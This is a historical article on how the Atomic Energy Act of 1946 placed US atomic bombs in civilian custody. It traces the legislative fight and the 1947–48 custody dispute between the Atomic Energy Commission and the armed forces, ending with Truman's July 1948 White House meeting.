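# Civilian custody of atomic weapons under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

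## The bomb, its parts and the meaning of custody

From January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held every US atomic bomb, while the armed forces trained to drop them. Congress had made this arrangement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act also let the President direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. President Harry Truman began lasting transfers in 1950, and later presidents transferred many more weapons. By 1967 the military held the whole finished stockpile, although the principle of the law had not changed.

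Officials argued over custody, which here means physical possession of weapons and the duty to account for them, protect them and keep them in working order. It does not include the authority to use them. The Commission's side held that civilians should have custody in peacetime. The military answered that no force could be ready to fight with weapons that someone else kept.

### Fissile material and the two-part bomb

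An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction of splitting atoms, and very few materials will sustain one fast enough to explode. In the 1940s bomb makers could use uranium-235 or plutonium. Both are called fissile material today, while the Act of 1946 uses the term "fissionable material". Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it took enormous plants. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so the Americans had to make it in reactors.

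Producing this fuel took almost all the money and labour spent on the wartime bomb project, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs on Japan?* By July 1945 there was enough fuel for three bombs and nearly enough plutonium for a fourth, and the factories could produce fuel for just under three and a half more each month.

The stockpile grew far more slowly than that. On 3 April 1947 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman on how many bombs there were. The number was left blank in the written report, and Lilienthal supplied it aloud. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an official account that was originally secret, puts it at about 13, none of them assembled. If production had continued at the summer 1945 rate, there would have been material for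 more than sixty. Truman was shocked. With so few bombs, whoever held the fissile material held all of American atomic power. The shortage began to look temporary only after weapon tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948.

The fissile part of a bomb was also small compared with everything around it. In the device that the Army tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, some 5,000 pounds of high explosive surrounded about 13½ pounds of plutonium, according to a report to the Secretary of War that Wellerstein reproduces in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. The explosive compressed the plutonium until a runaway chain reaction began.

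Bombs in the early stockpile had two parts. The nonnuclear assembly consisted of the casing, explosives and electronics. The nuclear component was a removable capsule of fissile material, stored separately until someone put it into the bomb. Without the capsule, the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion.

The clearest account of how this worked in practice is *Final Evaluation Report Mk IV Mod 0 FM Bomb* (Hoffman, Ayers and colleagues, 1949), an engineering report on the bomb that replaced the wartime design. The Mark IV's case was about five feet across and more than ten feet long. Hoffman and colleagues expected the crew to insert the nuclear material during the flight, which would take roughly half an hour. Checks on the ground would take under two hours if technicians had already fitted the detonators at a rear base. The older Mark III needed at least eight hours and a larger team,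 who had to take the bomb almost completely apart in the field and rebuild it. A tested Mark IV without its nuclear material could go about two weeks before it needed checking again.

This mattered a good deal for custody. The forces could keep the bulky part near their bombers while the Commission kept the capsule, ready to send by air. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, call the two-part design the key to how the custody quarrel eventually ended, because it let officials divide the problem and settle it gradually. (Later "sealed-pit" weapons, with the fissile material built in permanently, removed that option.)

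### Who held the bombs

In 1945 and 1946 the Army had custody of atomic weapons through the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Corps of Engineers had set up in August 1942 to develop the bomb. Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge of the project soon afterwards. The District and the wider effort around it are better known as the Manhattan Project. The District built the factories, oversaw the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and kept what they produced. The Department of Defense history dates the first transfer of nuclear components to 13 July 1945, when Groves's deputy signed a receipt for the plutonium in the test device. On paper, this transferred the plutonium from the scientists to the Army, which detonated the device three days later.

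During the years of military custody, the Manhattan Project held the bombs, not the airmen who would fly the missions, and it kept its secrets from most of the armed forces too. According to a count quoted by Wainstein and colleagues, just after the war the Army Air Forces had a few aircraft modified to carry the bomb and only six men qualified to arm it. Groves was also losing the civilians who knew how to assemble the bomb. In the summer of 1946 he formed an Army engineer battalion at Sandia Base, outside Albuquerque, to take over assembly, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997* (2002). The Manhattan Project handed its stockpile to the Commission in the last weeks of that year.

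The Commission had five full-time civilian members and a civilian general manager, and it ran the atomic programme until early 1975. The armed forces followed the Commission's military work, and often contested it, through the Military Liaison Committee, which the Act created. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint service organisation formed in January 1947 with Groves as its first chief, trained crews and guarded, maintained and assembled bombs. Congress oversaw the Commission, and later the Defense Department's nuclear work, through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services acting together, approved the war plans and told the Commission how many bombs those plans required.

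### Five powers

Supporters of "civilian control" of atomic weapons did not always want the same thing. The phrase can cover at least five powers, which did not all change hands at the same time.

| Power | In 1945 and 1946 | From 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the fissile material | Manhattan Project | The Commission |
| Designing and making weapons | Manhattan Project | The Commission and its laboratories |
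| Setting how many are made | Manhattan Project, which made as many as it could during the war | The President, after hearing the Commission and the armed forces |
| Holding the weapons | Manhattan Project | The Commission, unless the President directed otherwise |
| Ordering their use | Army commanders under a standing order; from 10 August 1945, the President | The President |

An agency can have one of these powers and very little of another. In 1949 Lilienthal's Commission held the entire stockpile, but he could not stop what he thought was an arbitrary military demand for a much larger one. Later the armed forces held thousands of weapons that they had not designed or built and could not use without the President's authority. Whether civilians lost control when custody was transferred therefore depends on the other four powers, above all the power to order use.

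### The six responsibilities of 1948

The services themselves spelled out what a custodian did. In the last week of May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee and the Commission met in New Mexico to discuss moving the stockpile to the armed forces. There the Committee presented a definition of custody, which the Department of Defense history preserves. It lists six responsibilities:

1. Accounting for every weapon and every part, whether nuclear or not.
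2. Protecting them physically while they are in store.
3. Inspecting them, both routinely and for operations.
4. Repairing parts that need it, so far as the custodian is able.
5. Letting combat crews train with the weapons, for instance in drills and manoeuvres.
6. Letting scientists go on studying the weapons, so that they can find better ways to design, store or use them.

The list does not include authority to fire the weapons. Much of it is careful warehouse work. The people who wrote it wanted the stockpile transferred, but some of the tasks supported each side of the argument. Training supported military custody, since crews had to handle the bombs they might one day drop. Scientific study supported custody by the Commission, whose laboratories were still improving the design. The condition attached to repair left open whether soldiers were capable of it, which was one of the points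 in dispute.

A military service could also guard a bomb, and even maintain it, without having custody of it. Wainstein and colleagues point out that from 1947 the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project was responsible for the security of the weapons while the Commission had custody of them.

### The order of 10 August 1945

Presidential control over the use of the bomb dates from the day after the attack on Nagasaki, almost a year before the Act. Until then, Truman had exercised very little control.

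The Army had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki under a single order. On 25 July 1945 the War Department instructed General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, to drop the first bomb after about 3 August on one of four named cities. He was to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready, and the War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) set no limit on their number. Groves drafted the order, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army Chief of Staff, George Marshall, approved it.

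Accounts differ on Truman's part in the decision to use the bomb. The Department of Energy's history office credits him with the ultimate authorisation. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an essay on the website The President and the Bomb, says that he informally gave spoken assent to plans already in motion and approved nothing in writing. Groves later called it a decision of "noninterference". The United States did not then treat the choice as the President's alone, since a wartime agreement with Britain required its consent too.

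The second attack shows how loose the arrangement was. The planners had meant to drop the second bomb on 10 August, but the forecast for that day was poor. Officials on Tinian, the island base in the Pacific, decided that the July order already gave them the authority to act, and they moved the attack forward a day without consulting anyone in Washington. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, cites Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin, who argue that tighter control from Washington could have avoided the attack. It also cites Robert Maddox, who thinks a second bomb was necessary to stop Japanese hardliners from explaining away the first.

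On 10 August Groves reported to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready sooner than expected. It could leave New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, for use in the first suitable weather after the 17th or 18th. Marshall wrote on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told the cabinet that the atomic bombing was to stop. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman stopped it because he found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. It is unclear exactly when Marshall saw the memo. The evidence for Truman's motive comes largely from Wallace, whose account Wellerstein believes. Others have suggested that Truman feared another bomb would upset the surrender talks, which had just begun.

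On 14 August, with Japan still holding out, Truman told the British ambassador that there was now no alternative to ordering an atomic attack on Tokyo. News of the surrender came later that day.

All of this happened while the Army held every bomb and all the material for more. The halt took effect because Groves obeyed it and telephoned Los Alamos to say that the next plutonium core should not leave for Tinian. Civilian custody later added a physical check to the President's authority, since the forces could not drop bombs they did not have. Even so, the rule about who could order their use stayed unwritten for three years. In May 1948, the same month as the list of six responsibilities, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked who in the government could authorise an atomic attack, and raised the possibility that the Joint Chiefs might act on their own initiative. The State Department replied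 that it had never officially considered the question. That September the National Security Council, the President's senior advisory body on defence and foreign policy, put in writing that the decision was the President's. As The President and the Bomb stresses, this was policy and not statute. The Act of 1946 covered who would make and hold the weapons, but had no rule on who could order their use.

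## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided

Truman asked Congress for an atomic energy law on 3 October 1945, and Congress took ten months to pass one. Two competing bills would each have transferred the atomic programme from the Manhattan Project to a new commission. The dispute was over whether serving military officers could sit on that commission and run its staff.

### The War Department's bill

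The first bill was named after Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, but neither man wrote it. May told the House that it came from the War Department (Congressional Record, 17 July 1946). William Marbury, a lawyer, and Brigadier General Kenneth Royall drafted it. In 1948 Royall, by then Army Secretary, would ask who could authorise an atomic attack.

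The first draft of the bill provided for nine commissioners, four of them military. The commissioners would have served indefinite terms, and the President could have removed them only on limited grounds. The War Department's advisers revised the draft over the summer, but the bill that reached Congress still let serving officers join the commission. Since the commissioners would work part-time, much of the power would lie with a full-time administrator and a deputy, both of whom could be officers. The administrator would have to keep the deputy fully informed. Critics suspected a plan to give one job to the Army and the other to the Navy.

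Robert Patterson made a serious case for the War Department when he told May's committee on 9 October that the bill reflected the views of the people most responsible for developing the bomb. The bill followed principles set by the Interim Committee, which Stimson had appointed in May 1945. The members Patterson named were all civilians, including three scientists who had run wartime research, and Groves attended only as an adviser. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* nonetheless describes the Interim Committee as composed largely of military officials.

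The Army could also cite its record of producing the bomb in under three years. It already had trained people, contractors and security rules, while a new board would have to build up its own. Several witnesses doubted that the peace would last. Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University told the committee that the country still needed to be prepared. Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime scientific research, said that the state of the world demanded a strong United States. Three of the bomb's leading physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, also found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

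### The scientists' campaign

The revolt came from scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. May had allowed only one day of hearings. The physicists Edward Condon and Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", and Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby. Scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and won support from the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October.

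The scientists objected most to what the bill would do to research. Breaches of security could bring ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000. Szilard and a Chicago colleague, H. L. Anderson, told the committee that such rules would keep young scientists out of the field. According to the Nuclear Museum, Edward Levi, a law professor who helped the Chicago group, complained that the bill amounted to a judgement on how research is best done. Another objection, in a petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge, was that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the President or anyone else for policy, and that their own security rules could hide their decisions from critics.

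None of the scientists' objections that the National WWII Museum reports concerned who should store finished bombs. The scientists were defending their laboratories, and they seem to have supported the bill for reasons other than civilian custody of weapons.

May's committee approved its bill on 8 November. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held the bill up with a procedural manoeuvre, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support. May said the following July that the bill was still on the House calendar, so the museum's account that it passed the House easily cannot be right.

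### McMahon's bill and the Vandenberg amendment

McMahon had meanwhile persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy, with himself as chairman. Its eleven members included Vandenberg and Johnson, according to the American Institute of Physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which provided for full-time commissioners and made no exception for serving officers.

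Truman endorsed the main points. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve on it. He would have preferred three members. He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissile material.

Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* lists four reasons Groves opposed the bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. He objected to full-time posts because he expected part-time ones to attract more eminent people. He also opposed civilian custody of the weapons.

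On 16 February 1946 news broke that a Soviet official, Igor Gouzenko, had defected in Canada and that the authorities there had arrested 22 people. Groves told McMahon's committee in closed session that a British physicist had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. Both helped the military side. The senators rewrote the section "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". Time's *The Congress* summed up five months of argument in the committee as a dispute over whether civilians or the military should guard the secret.

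Vandenberg proposed a compromise amendment that kept officers off the commission but gave the armed forces a formal voice through the Military Liaison Committee. When reporters asked Truman about it on 14 March, he admitted that he had not read it. According to a transcript published by the Truman Library (1946), he said that the armed forces should be consulted, but that it was a mistake to believe "that only the military can guard the national security". He said responsibility should rest with civilians who answered directly to the President, who was already commander in chief.

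The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by voice vote, without dissent. The bill met more opposition in the House. When debate opened there on 17 July, Representative Clare Boothe Luce asked for more time, saying that members who had worked on the bill for six months were still confused. The House changed the bill substantially. The Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946) reported that the House voted 99 to 94 to strike out a provision on sharing information about industrial uses with other countries. The House also put one military representative on the commission. It passed the amended bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79.

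A conference of the two houses then undid most of the changes. Vandenberg had won the armed forces their liaison committee, but according to Time he led the senators who refused to accept a military commissioner, and the House backed down. Both houses accepted the resulting bill on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### The commissioners and their advisers

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* has 21 sections. In the first, the U.S. Congress set peaceful aims, such as public welfare and world peace, but made them all subject to the "paramount objective" of common defence and security. Congress also warned that it would have to revise the law as people learned more about atomic energy.

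Section 2 created the Atomic Energy Commission. The President chose its five members, with the Senate's consent, and named one of them chairman. Three members made a quorum. The President could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Disagreement over policy was not a listed ground for removal, so commissioners had some protection if they gave unwelcome advice.

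The first commissioners had less secure tenure than their successors because their terms all ended on 1 August 1948, two years after the Act became law and three months before a presidential election. After that, members would serve five-year terms, staggered so that one ended each year.

Congress ensured that the commissioners would be civilians, though no clause of the Act calls them that. The Act barred commissioners from other employment, and an older law, whose principle Truman's letter traced to 1870, kept serving Army officers out of civil office. Section 2 lifted that bar, and similar ones, only for the director of the Division of Military Application, who had to be a member of the armed forces. The division was one of four under the general manager, along with research, production and engineering. An officer therefore ran the Commission's weapons work, but the commissioners appointed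 him and decided which of their powers his division would exercise.

The phrase "from civilian life" does appear in the rules for the General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine members whom the President appointed for six-year terms. The committee had to meet at least four times a year. It advised the Commission on scientific and technical questions about materials, production and research, but had no power to make decisions.

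### How the armed forces could appeal

The Military Liaison Committee had stronger rights. The secretaries of war and the navy chose its members and decided how many there would be. The Committee could also appeal, for example if the Commission planned to store bombs at a site that the Army thought too far from its bombers.

The Commission had to consult the Committee on every matter the Committee considered related to military applications, so it could not avoid consultation by calling a matter civilian. The Act lists the storage of bombs as one such matter, along with their development, manufacture and use. The Commission also had to keep the Committee fully informed, and the Committee had to tell the Commission about all atomic work in the War and Navy Departments.

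Next, the Committee could send the Commission a written recommendation to choose another site, which the Commission could reject. If the Committee then concluded that the plan would adversely affect the responsibilities of either department, it could refer the dispute to the two secretaries. If either secretary agreed, he could take the matter to the President, whose decision was final. The Committee could use the same procedure when the Commission had failed to act, for example by not building a storage site.

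The officers had no veto. They could reach the President through this route only by first convincing a civilian secretary, and the section did not require the Commission to suspend its plan in the meantime. Still, the appeal gave the President, rather than the Commission, the final say in a serious military dispute. He could also take the weapons away from the Commission altogether.

### Secrecy and Congress

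Section 10 created a new category of secret, "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. This information was secret from the moment it existed, whoever discovered it, unless the Commission decided it could safely be published. In most other fields, a document becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

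The act gave the scientists a civilian agency, but without much of the openness they had wanted from it. Its penalties were harsher than those that had alarmed them in the May-Johnson bill. A person who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Contractors had to keep employees away from the data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated them and the Commission had approved their access. Congress restored the aim of sharing industrial information with other nations, but barred any exchange until it had declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed.

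Secrecy on this scale made ordinary oversight difficult, so section 15 set up the Joint Committee, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five from either house could belong to the same party. The committee received every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy and could compel witnesses to appear. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", but the Act put no such duty on the War and Navy Departments. If weapons moved from the Commission to the armed forces, Congress might hear less about them, although the Joint Committee could still call officials to testify.

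### Who owned the material and made the bombs

Section 5 made all fissile material in the United States the property of the Commission. Anyone who already owned some would receive compensation. The Commission could lend material for research or medicine, but could not lend any one applicant enough to make a bomb. Section 4 also gave it ownership of every plant able to produce fissile material in quantity. Private contractors could continue to operate the plants, as they had during the war.

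Section 4 required the President, at least once a year, to set the quantity of fissile material the Commission would produce. Section 6 required a separate decision for weapons, which the Commission could produce only with the President's "express consent and direction", also renewed at least once a year. A president could therefore ask for more plutonium without ordering more bombs. The commissioners could advise on both quantities but could not start production on their own authority.

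These rules bound the armed forces as well as private citizens. Section 5 made it a crime for any "person" to possess or transfer fissile material without the Commission's authorisation, and section 6 did the same for making, transferring or acquiring atomic weapons. Section 18 defined "person" to include agencies of the United States. An officer who deliberately took a bomb from a Commission store without authority could go to prison for five years, or face the death penalty if he meant to injure the United States.

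### The missing word

Civilian custody of atomic weapons follows from several separate provisions of the Act, none of which expressly gives the Commission custody. The word "custody" appears only once, in a section 9 clause that let the President include other property held by the Manhattan Engineer District in the transfer to the Commission.

The main custody provision is in section 9, which ordered the President to transfer to the Commission all government interests in "all atomic weapons and parts thereof", including the existing stockpile. Sections 4 and 6 made the Commission the producer of new material and new weapons, so it would also have initial custody of later bombs. Sections 5 and 6 made it illegal for anyone else to take material or weapons without authority. The only clause written specifically for transferring weapons to the armed forces is in section 6, which allowed the President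 to order their delivery.

These clauses can be read more loosely. Section 9 transferred ownership, but an owner can let someone else look after its property. Section 12 allowed the Commission to use the staff of other government agencies, with their consent, and section 10 let the President call on any agency to protect the Commission's property. Soldiers could therefore guard and service the bombs for the Commission, as the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project soon did. The Act did not define when such help would become military custody. People in 1946 still understood the general intention, since Groves had objected to this feature of the bill. The vagueness mattered more later, when officials had to decide who was responsible for a particular weapon at a particular base.

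### The President's power to deliver

One sentence in section 6 allowed presidents to end civilian custody. It let the President direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver fissile material or weapons to the armed forces, in whatever quantities he chose, "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". He could also direct the Commission to authorise the forces to make or acquire atomic weapons themselves.

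Congress attached very few conditions to the President's power to order the delivery of weapons. The Commission had no right to refuse or delay an order. The President did not have to put the order in writing, declare an emergency, consult the Joint Committee or set a date for the weapons' return. He could order the delivery of one bomb or all of them. Congress could respond afterwards by holding hearings or changing the law, but that would take time, and a president could veto a new bill.

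Only Congress could undo some parts of civilian control. The President could not give the armed forces ownership of the reactors and uranium plants, because section 4 made the Commission their exclusive owner. Read literally, section 5 also kept the Commission as legal owner of the fissile material inside a bomb after the bomb had gone to the military. But Congress left custody of the weapons to the President's judgement, which fits Truman's argument in March 1946 that civilian responsibility should run directly to the commander in chief.

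The Act has no rule on who may order the use of a nuclear weapon. The sentence containing the words "for such use as he deems necessary" concerns the delivery of weapons to the armed forces. It lets the President judge whether the forces need the weapons and for what purpose, but does not specify whose order a commander who already has a bomb must wait for. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* therefore treats it as a rule about custody, while noting that people often cite the Act as the statutory basis for the President's authority to launch a nuclear weapon. The wording explains why, since it seems natural that a President who decides what use the weapons are for also decides when to fire them. Congress also listed the "use" of bombs among the subjects for consultation with the Military Liaison Committee, but a right to be consulted gave nobody the power to order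 an attack.

This gap mattered little while the Commission held the bombs. Once a president had transferred weapons to the armed forces in peacetime, only policy and military discipline required commanders to wait for his order before using them.

In 1954 Congress replaced the law with a new Atomic Energy Act, largely to let private companies develop nuclear power. Section 91b of the new act kept the delivery power. The provisions on making and holding weapons did not change substantially, according to The President and the Bomb, and presidents could keep moving the stockpile to the armed forces without a vote in Congress.

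## The custody dispute and Truman's refusal, 1947–1948

The Commission took possession of the stockpile at midnight on 31 December 1946. Truman's order of that day, *Executive Order 9816* (Truman Library), gave it all fissile material and every atomic weapon, along with the factories and civilian staff of the Manhattan Engineer District. The Secretary of War could ask to keep particular records or other items of the District's property, and if the Commission objected, the President would decide. The order had no such procedure for weapons.

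In the December negotiations over the handover, the War Department had already asked to keep and store some bombs and fissile material itself. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the Commission saw no need to settle the matter then.

For the next three months the Commission could settle very little. Until April 1947, conservative senators fought the appointment of its chairman, Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. One of them, Kenneth McKellar, said publicly that Lilienthal might be a communist.

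On 3 April, while still waiting for the Senate to vote on his nomination, Lilienthal told Truman how few bombs there were. The most detailed account of the briefing is in *Atomic Shield*, by the Commission's official historians, Hewlett and Duncan (1972). The Commission's written report explained why none of the roughly 13 bombs was assembled. Civilian teams had always done that work, but they had broken up, and the Army had not finished training its own. Some critical parts were scarce, and the reactors that made plutonium were in a precarious state. Truman asked what the Commission proposed to do. As Lilienthal began to answer, the White House press secretary came in and said the Senate had rejected a motion to send the nominations back to committee. Lilienthal lost his train of thought, and they left the policy decisions for later.

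### The military's requests

In the summer of 1947 it was unclear who had custody of the bomb parts at Sandia Base. Army Colonel Gilbert Dorland was personally responsible for them. He took orders about them from the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, but his military superior at the base reported to Groves. The Commission wanted to make its own manager in New Mexico, Carroll Tyler, responsible instead. At a meeting on 13 August, Groves objected that Tyler could not answer for the stockpile unless he also commanded the troops guarding it. He suggested asking the President to transfer every weapon to the armed forces. Instead, the two sides agreed on a joint directive dividing the duties at Sandia, and the Commission gave up its claim to complete authority over custody there.

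Hewlett and Duncan judge that the directive worked well. It did not satisfy Lieutenant General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee and feared that the forces could not reach the bombs quickly in a crisis. In September he asked the service secretaries for support. All of them gave it, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, but Hewlett and Duncan describe the results as discouraging. The Navy was willing to support him. Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, expected the forces to receive the weapons eventually but preferred an agreement that recognised both points of view.

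Brereton made a formal request on 12 November, writing that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons". A week later an admiral on his committee raised the matter with Lilienthal in person. According to the Department of Defense history, the military argued that the forces could not get at the bombs instantly, and could not rely on them anyway without experience of storing and maintaining them. Lilienthal was not much impressed, and complained in turn that nobody had told the Commission about a forthcoming exercise with atomic weapons, so it could not send observers.

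On 16 December the Committee gave its reasons in writing. It argued that shared responsibility between the Commission and the forces would complicate the procedure for an atomic attack, and that commanders needed to place weapons where their plans required them. However, it conceded that the services were "not staffed and trained at the present time" to look after the stockpile, and proposed a gradual handover.

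The Commission refused to transfer custody mainly because the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project lacked the skill to maintain the bombs. Under that concession, the Project's crews could practise only under Commission supervision and had to return every bomb at the end of each exercise, which limited their chance to gain that skill. In a study of 1 March 1948 the Commission repeated that the forces were not ready and offered a joint training programme. Two days later Lilienthal told the Committee that only the President could decide.

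Brereton then turned to James Forrestal, who had become the first Secretary of Defense the previous September. As Secretary of the Navy, Forrestal had advised against putting atomic energy under civilians alone. His staff drafted a letter to Truman. Before signing it, Forrestal asked General Spaatz, by now the Air Force Chief of Staff, whether the forces could take over the bombs immediately. Spaatz wanted military custody but admitted that he did not know enough to be sure. Forrestal put the letter aside until Brereton's successor, Donald Carpenter, a civilian and former vice-president of the Remington Arms Company, had studied the question.

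### Bradbury's objections and Carpenter's compromise

The bombs were difficult to look after. Hewlett and Duncan compare producing one to building a modern aeroplane rather than an artillery shell. The wartime scientists had made the first few largely by trial and error. Most of them had since left Los Alamos, leaving behind no production lines or printed operating manuals. Their successors did not know whether explosive charges cast in 1945 would behave the same way two or three years later.

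Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, made the technical case for the Commission when Carpenter and the commissioners visited New Mexico in the last week of May 1948. He said someone had to keep inspecting and testing the weapons to make sure they would work and to find ways of improving them. He did not believe soldiers could become skilled enough to recognise what needed improving. He wanted the bombs to stay with civilian specialists, who would hand them over in an emergency under a procedure agreed with the forces.

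Major General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves at the Special Weapons Project, replied the next day. He said that a bomb would be reliable only if the men who had to use it had handled, assembled and repaired it beforehand. He added that the weapons should be under a single military command, ready for an emergency.

Carpenter thought he could reconcile the two. The forces had shown that they could carry out all but one of the six responsibilities the Committee presented that week. The exception was the scientific study of the weapons, for which the Commission's scientists needed only access to them. This was a good answer to Bradbury, whose argument was stronger on research than on maintenance. By early 1950 military technicians were inspecting and maintaining the stockpile themselves, under Commission supervision.

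Carpenter also had a safeguard in mind, which he described some years later. The armed forces would have custody, and the Secretary of Defense could order weapons out of storage, but the order would have to pass down two separate chains of command so that no officer below the Secretary could release a bomb alone. Carpenter believed the Commission would accept a transfer on these terms. The Office of the Secretary of Defense history concludes that he had "grossly misjudged" the Commission.

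### Forrestal's case and Lilienthal's

At Carpenter's request, Nichols wrote a memorandum arguing that the armed forces should have the weapons, mainly for the sake of unity of command. He wanted authority to run "straight and clean" from the President to the units that would fight, and to include control of their equipment. If two masters controlled a single function, someone might fail to act, "not necessarily from irresponsibility nor from willful neglect but from confusion". He also argued that planners had to know each weapon's exact location and condition.

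Forrestal made the same argument to Truman in July and warned that divided responsibility could be disastrous in a surprise attack. He gave three further reasons for a transfer:

- Crews had to know the weapon before they used it in combat. They needed to recognise its defects and be able to make alterations in an emergency, and they could gain that confidence only by constantly inspecting and handling real bombs.
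- The forces could store bombs in the best strategic locations and deliver them promptly once the President approved their use.
- Military experience with the bombs would help the laboratories design better ones.

The Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries supported the request. Forrestal said the forces would need four months to prepare.

The argument that a transfer would save time was weaker in 1948 than it sounded. Early that year, according to Wainstein and colleagues, Air Force planners could count on only two bomb assembly teams, each of which needed at least a day per bomb. A transfer would not have removed that delay, although more practice might have shortened it. Forrestal had a stronger case for forward storage. In September military planners told Truman that storage sites in Britain would save ten days in an emergency, and Lilienthal had admitted in June that the Commission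 could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

Lilienthal rejected Nichols's proposals on 18 June, telling the Committee that the disadvantages of the transfer would outweigh its advantages. He thought the atomic bomb differed from other weapons because moving or using it could have grave diplomatic consequences. Because the Act had also given the decision on custody to the President personally, he thought the two agencies should not treat the matter as a dispute over jurisdiction or press a recommendation on Truman that the President had not requested. Finally, he made the same argument as Bradbury, that the Commission had the skill and that the same people could both look after the weapons and improve them.

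He also suspected that the military wanted more than the bombs. He thought it was forcing the custody issue to get answers to much larger questions that the government had not settled, such as whether the United States would use atomic weapons at all, and against what targets.

Commissioner Lewis Strauss still hoped for a compromise and urged Forrestal to talk to Lilienthal before going to Truman. The two men had lunch at the Pentagon on 23 June. Forrestal's press office had prepared a statement announcing the transfer but never issued it. On 24 June the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin.

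Forrestal met all the commissioners on 30 June, but the two sides did not resolve their dispute, despite the crisis. Vannevar Bush argued that if technical problems stood in the way, the government should identify them and train people to deal with them. Lilienthal disagreed, saying that matters of public policy deserved public debate. They agreed only that each side would put its case to the President.

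### The meeting of 21 July 1948

Truman heard the two cases at the White House on 21 July, in a meeting that Lilienthal timed at fifteen minutes. Lilienthal began dictating his notes as soon as he returned to his office and finished them at home the next morning. The notes survive, with gaps, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). Forrestal's much shorter diary entry appears in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948).

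Carpenter had wanted Lilienthal to come alone, but Lilienthal insisted on bringing the other four commissioners. Forrestal brought Carpenter, Royall and the Secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington. Truman looked "worn and grim". In Wellerstein's reconstruction, Forrestal wanted Lilienthal to speak first, but Lilienthal refused because the military wanted the change. Forrestal's deputy then began reading a dense letter aloud. When he proposed to read the supporting papers too, Truman snapped, "I can read."

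Lilienthal took the hint and did not read his own letter aloud. He said it covered the technical questions, which the President could study later. The important matter was broad policy, he said, which Truman would weigh as chief magistrate and not only as commander of the armed forces. He added that Truman had thought about these questions more than any other living man, so advising him would be "like trying to teach grandmother how to spin". Truman chuckled. When Lilienthal recalled the fight to pass a law for civilian control, Truman remarked that they still had to fight to save those principles.

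Symington did not help the military's case. He compared the bomb to manufactured goods, which a company improves when its salesmen hear customers' complaints. He mentioned a scientist at Los Alamos who doubted that the law allowed the military to have the bomb and probably did not think the country should use it anyway. Truman said he did not think the country should use it either, unless it was absolutely necessary. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. He said it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

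Forrestal tried to rescue the argument by appealing to Truman's own experience with weapons. Royall then complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going to weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Truman said he could not decide something so important at once. On the way out Forrestal patted Lilienthal's arm and said, "Well, Dave, the amenities were observed."

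Lilienthal plainly enjoyed telling this story, and he portrayed Symington and Royall as an opponent would. Forrestal's entry doesn't mention their remarks or Truman's comment about women and children, but it does record Truman saying that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

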